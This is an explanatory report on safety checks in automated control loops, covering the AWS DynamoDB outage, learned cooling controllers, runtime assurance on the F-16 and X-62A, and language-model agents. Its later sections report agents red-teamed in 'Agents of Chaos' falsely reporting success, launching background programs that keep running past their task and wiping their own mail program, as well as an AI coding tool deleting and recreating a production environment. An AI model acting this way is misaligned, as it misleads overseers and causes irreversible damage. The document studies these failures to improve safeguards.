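Late on 19 October 2025, a control loop at Amazon Web Services (AWS) erased the network addresses of the database service DynamoDB in the Northern Virginia region. Customers' programs and the many AWS services that depend on DynamoDB could no longer find it.

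The loop maintains DNS records, which computers use to look up a service's address. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the DNS Planner monitors the health and capacity of the load balancers and periodically writes a plan that lists load balancers with a weight for each. Three copies of the DNS Enactor apply the plans, running independently in separate groups of data centres so that updates continue if one fails. In MAPE-K terms, the Planner monitors, analyses and plans, and the Enactors execute.

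The failure unfolded in six steps:

1. One Enactor picked up a plan, checked that it was newer than the plan in force, and started updating the service's endpoints one by one. Unusual delays forced it to retry several of them.
2. Meanwhile, the Planner wrote many newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied one of these to every endpoint.
3. The fast Enactor then started a clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
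4. At the same time, the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional endpoint and overwrote the new plan with its old one.
5. The clean-up deleted the old plan because of its age. That plan was now in force, so the endpoint lost all its addresses.
6. Without an active plan, the records were in an inconsistent state, and no Enactor could apply another plan. Engineers had to repair them by hand.

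The loop did not guarantee that a plan was still the newest when it took effect. Suppose the slow Enactor held plan 100 while plan 99 was in force, so its check passed. By the time it wrote to the main endpoint, plan 130 was in force, but the Enactor did not check again. Each write was a transaction, which kept two Enactors from mixing their changes to one record, but the check was outside the transaction. If writes had succeeded only when the existing plan was older, the slow Enactor's write would have failed at step 4, however late it came.

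A language-model agent that reads a system's state, thinks for 45 seconds and then acts can make the same error. Checking the plan when the agent proposes it isn't enough if the command runs later.

Engineers found the source of the fault within 50 minutes and restored the records at 2:25 a.m., two hours and 37 minutes after the failure. AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race condition and add protection against incorrect plans. AWS does not explain why the first Enactor was so slow.

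### Loops that did not recover

The whole event lasted more than 14 hours, because other loops failed to settle once the database was back.

One of them manages the physical servers that host customers' virtual machines. It holds a lease on each server and renews it every few minutes with a check that needs DynamoDB. Leases expired during the outage. The loop then tried to renew them all, but there were so many that attempts timed out and the loop queued them again.

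This can go on indefinitely. Suppose a manager handles 100 attempts per second, each attempt lapses after 60 seconds, and the manager still spends time on lapsed ones. A queue of 5,000 clears in 50 seconds. With a queue of 20,000, the manager completes 6,000 in the first minute, then spends 140 seconds on attempts that have already lapsed, while their replacements lapse in the queue. Such a loop recovers from small disturbances but gets stuck after a large one. AWS engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of the managers, and the loop had recovered all its leases at 5:28 a.m., three hours after the database recovered.

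Another loop removes failing equipment from AWS's network load balancers. It brought new servers into service before their network settings had reached them, so its health checks alternated between failing and passing on healthy equipment. The loop repeatedly removed and restored that equipment, and the extra work slowed the checks further. This is the flapping that Kubernetes tries to prevent, but here a wrong measurement caused it. At 9:36 a.m. engineers turned off the automatic removal of whole zones, which resolved the connection errors. AWS planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove this way, so that a false reading does less damage.

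### Learned planners for cooling

Google put neural networks into a control loop for data-centre cooling. At first the networks only made recommendations, and staff decided whether to follow them. MIT Technology Review (2018) put the savings at around 40 per cent of cooling energy. Operators found the recommendations laborious to carry out, so Google let the software act directly.

*Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a control loop that runs every five minutes. The loop reads thousands of sensors, and neural networks predict how possible actions will affect energy use and temperature. The software drops low-confidence actions and checks the rest against the operators' limits. The data centre's own control system then checks the chosen action against a separate set of limits before carrying it out.

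Monitoring continues after the action. If the system breaks a safety limit, it automatically moves to a neutral state, gradually enough to avoid a jolt. Operators can also leave AI control at any time, and ordinary rules then take over. This resembles the Simplex design, except that the automatic handover happens after a violation, while Simplex switches before one. The checks on each action are meant to make the handover rare.

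Savings rose from 12 per cent at launch to about 30 per cent nine months later. These figures are measured against past performance, so they would also include gains from any other improvements to the equipment. Gamble and Gao also say they gave up some savings by keeping the software within a narrow operating range for safety.

The system's algorithm is less well established than its results. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as reinforcement learning, because no public primary source rules out predictive control. The distinction matters little for safety. The networks only make predictions, and a search chooses the action, so the operators' limits on actions hold even when a prediction is wrong.

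A later trial gives much more detail. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar algorithm on the cooling plants of a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building. Every five minutes it had up to a minute to choose 12 settings, so it could take about six minutes to respond to a change. It sampled 100,000 permitted combinations, and a group of networks predicted the energy use of each and its effect on 24 measurements that had limits, such as temperatures. The software discarded a combination if

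$$\mu + \alpha\sigma > u$$

where $\mu$ is the networks' average prediction for a measurement, $\sigma$ measures their disagreement, $\alpha$ sets the degree of caution and $u$ is the limit. It usually chose the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, adjusted for uncertainty, and sometimes tried another to learn more.

The system also had 59 limits on actions, which held by construction, while its 24 limits on measurements held only if the predictions were right. Averaged over one of the trials, the learned controller met the measurement limits most of the time, at a rate comparable to the building's ordinary rules. Both sometimes broke limits that people had set too tightly, which the researchers and the equipment supplier, Trane, then revised. In other cases, the limits on actions conflicted and left no permitted action. A formal proof would have taken all these limits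 as given, but many of the practical difficulties came from writing them down.

In the historical data, the ordinary rules had nearly always chosen the same settings, so a network could predict energy use well while ignoring them. Such a network is useless for choosing an action. The researchers found the problem by changing one setting at a time, for example a chiller's target temperature by half a degree, and comparing the predicted effect with what engineers expected.

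The learned controller and the ordinary rules ran the plant on alternate days for three months at each site. To make the comparison fair, the researchers left out the two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other, even though engineers had tuned the ordinary rules beforehand. Its advantage was smaller in hot weather with high demand, when the equipment runs near its maximum and a controller has few options.

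Formal verification would have been hard to maintain here because the software retrained its networks every day, and a proof about one day's network would not cover the next day's. The sensors also drifted, and one recalibration made the readings jump.

### Breaking the parts on purpose

Operators rarely see every part of a loop fail in service, so some cause failures deliberately. Wang, Berger and colleagues (2022) did this in *SOL* for small learning programs that manage cloud servers. Microsoft's Azure cloud had 77 kinds of server management program, none of which learned on the server itself. The researchers estimated that 35 per cent of them could benefit from doing so. They tested SOL on one server, with faults chosen to match those that occur in production, so the results don't come from production use.

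SOL runs the model and the actuator, the part that changes the server, as separate loops. It has three layers of checks:

- **Data:** SOL discards any reading outside its plausible range before the model can learn from it.
- **Model:** SOL regularly compares the model's predictions with what happened. If they are poor, it substitutes a safe default but lets the model keep learning.
- **Actuator:** a separate test watches the effect on the server or its customers, and undoes the program's changes if the effect is bad.

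Each prediction also has an expiry time. If no valid prediction arrives in time, the actuator takes a conservative action. Amazon's Enactors had no such expiry, and a short enough one would have stopped the old plan.

The main test program decided every second whether to run processors faster than normal, which speeds up some work but wastes power on the rest.

| Fault | Result without the check | Result with it |
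|---|---|---|
| 5% of readings invalid | 17% lower performance | no loss |
| Model always chooses top speed, on work limited by the disk | 268% more power | 18% more power |
| Prediction 30 seconds late, just as the work stops | 36% more power | 3% more power |

The late prediction did little damage because the actuator waited at most five seconds before returning the processors to normal speed. To test the actuator check, the researchers left the server idle for a long period, and the check turned off the extra speed until activity returned.

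Another program moved rarely used data to slower memory while trying to keep at least 80 per cent of memory accesses fast. On a workload designed to be difficult for it, the program met this target 66 per cent of the time without checks and 90 per cent with all of them. The actuator check alone corrected brief lapses quickly but took several minutes to correct those that occurred when the model was wrong for a long time. This check responds to harm that has already begun, whereas the model check can stop bad predictions before they cause harm.

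### Runtime assurance in flight

The longest service record for runtime assurance comes from a system that supervises human pilots. The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system, Auto GCAS, uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a digital terrain map to predict collisions with the ground. If it predicts one, it waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g. The pilot can override it. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* credits it with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots since late 2014, including a student who lost consciousness in a hard turn. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives an earlier count of 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of such crashes.

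These figures are strong evidence for using a fallback and a switching rule, because an unconscious pilot is as unreliable a controller as any neural network. But counts of saves leave out needless pull-ups, which matter to pilots. The U.S. Air Force requires the system to activate only when necessary, which corresponds to transparency in the Simplex proofs.

Learned agents have flown the X-62A, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force uses to test flight-control software. The first flights were in early December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023), and DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 flights up to September 2023. They included mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour.

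The X-62A's protection system is older than its learned agents. The Air Current describes a system of "safety trips", proven in the late 1990s, that monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, the system disconnects the experimental controller, steadies the aircraft and gives control to a safety pilot. This let developers change the agents quickly. The Air Force Research Laboratory reports that its team could update an agent from flight data and fly it again within hours. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over the 21 flights. The team could not have repeated a full verification of the network after each change.

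*Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022) describes a planned test of a neural network for formation flying that has even more safety layers. A runtime-assurance module guards against collision with the lead aircraft, the test aircraft's safety trips act as a second switching layer, and a human pilot watches both.

Kohler also reports that safety pilots never had to use their switch to disengage the agent during the dogfights, a count that excludes automatic trips. Even if all 21 flights had been dogfights, zero pilot disengagements would be consistent, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate of up to 13 per cent of flights.

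The agent flew safely but not always well. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World*, by one of the developers, reports that pilots found the agent too aggressive when it closed in for a gunshot. The simulation had not matched real flight closely enough, and engineers added a limit on closing speed to the agent's training.

More recent tests on the X-62A used a gentler method than disconnecting the controller. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes software that blends the pilot's command with a backup manoeuvre, such as a return to level flight. The software repeatedly simulates the backup from the aircraft's current state to find how close it would come to a limit. The weight of the backup rises smoothly from 0, when there is plenty of room, to 1, when there is none. Over five flights and 14 tests, a pilot tried to break limits on g-force, altitude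 and position, and the software kept the aircraft within all of them.

A human flew these tests, so they do not show how the filter would work with a learned agent. A pilot trying to break the limits may well be a harder test than an agent trying to fly well, but an agent can change its commands faster than a pilot can. X-62A flights in April 2026 combined an agent and flight limits more directly. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes tests of an outside developer's agent and of stricter rules to keep autonomous aircraft within user-set limits.

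### Two weeks with language-model agents

In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran agents based on Claude Opus 4.6 and Kimi K2.5 around the clock on separate virtual machines. The agents had email accounts, a chat server, persistent memory and unrestricted command-line access, and they could rewrite their own instructions. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them fail, and the paper describes eleven cases.

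The longest-running failure was a conversation between two agents. A researcher who did not own them told them to reply to each other's messages with thoughts and a follow-up question, and they did so for at least nine days, using about 60,000 tokens. The researchers induced the loop on purpose, so it is not evidence that agents often fall into one by themselves. It does show how such a loop can escape notice, since about 280 tokens an hour would not trip an alarm for unusual activity. A cap on total tokens or a stated end condition would have stopped it.

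An earlier attempt to create a loop failed because the agent checked its files for about three minutes, found that nothing was changing and stopped. In another attempt, the agent was asked to keep watching a file. It started two background programs with no end condition, which would have kept running whatever the agent did next, and then reported that the setup was complete.

In several cases an agent reported success when the system's state showed otherwise. One agent, asked to delete an email containing a secret, had no tool for deleting email. With the requester's approval, it wiped its own mail program and reported that the secret was gone. The agent's owner then found the email still in the mailbox at the mail provider. That step was open-loop because the agent did not measure the result. Code that checked the mailbox afterwards would have caught the error.

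Other failures affected the parts around the model:

- The agents were supposed to check for work every 30 minutes, but these checks and other scheduled tasks often failed to start. A loop whose monitor may not run has no bounded reaction, however fast its planner is.
- The company that hosts Kimi K2.5 cut off answers on politically sensitive subjects with an "unknown error". Du and Chan treat a failed call like a lost packet, but these losses depended on the subject, so trying again did not reliably help.
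- One agent announced more than a dozen times that it would stop responding, then answered the next person who wrote. It had no way to mute the channel.

Shapira and colleagues state that their aim was to show that such failures exist, not to estimate how often they occur. Their agents ran without restrictions on tools, so the cases provide little evidence about agents behind a plan validator, but they do help an engineer decide what the validator should check.

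### An outage and a disputed cause

In February 2026 the Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that an AI agent was involved in an AWS outage two months earlier. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to change a customer-facing system. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Employees also described a second incident involving another Amazon tool.

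Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", not AI. It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, which helps customers track their spending, in one of 39 AWS regions. It also said the same mistake could happen with any developer tool or by hand. A spokesperson quoted in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* added that, by default, Kiro asks for permission before acting, and that users configure what it may do.

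The two accounts are compatible. The agent may have proposed a destructive plan, and the access controls may have failed to stop it. Amazon is right that the permissions were the part to fix, since no one can guarantee that a language model will never propose a deletion. But the agent's proposal was also a cause, because an engineer with the same permissions might not have deleted the environment.

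More incidents of this sort seem likely as companies give agents more operational work, though this is a forecast and not a record of incidents. Hochstein (2026), in *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, responds to a proposal that agents answer alerts first, with people called in only when an agent is stuck. Hochstein argues that this amounts to building control-system automation out of some of the most complex software ever made.

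AI can also contribute to an outage without operating anything. Faulty patches for security flaws that AI had found caused some of the outages of November 2026, according to *A failure of implementation* (Forlini, 2026). A tally of "AI-related outages" that included these would not be evidence about learned planners in control loops.

### What operators publish

Amazon's handling of its two outages shows how selective the public record is. AWS commits to publishing a summary only when an event has broad and significant effects on customers, and the DynamoDB failure met that standard. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* notes that AWS wrote an internal report on the Kiro event but never made it public. Outsiders know of that event mainly because employees spoke to a newspaper. If the access controls had blocked the deletion, there would probably be no public record of it.

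The reports also don't give an incident rate. Two incidents would be alarming in a thousand changes but might be fewer than human engineers cause in ten million, and Amazon has not published how many changes its agents make.

Google's cooling system could provide a much better estimate, but Gamble and Gao report no count of violations, failovers or rejected actions. A loop that runs every five minutes makes about 79,000 decisions in nine months at one site. If none of them had led to a violation, the violation rate would be below about 1 in 26,000 at 95 per cent confidence. That limit would be looser if successive decisions tend to fail together.

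Operators could publish counts of rejected proposals without describing any incident, because the checking code already processes every proposal. Kara and colleagues reported rejection rates for their simulators. Rejection rates from a live service would include the near misses that outage reports leave out.
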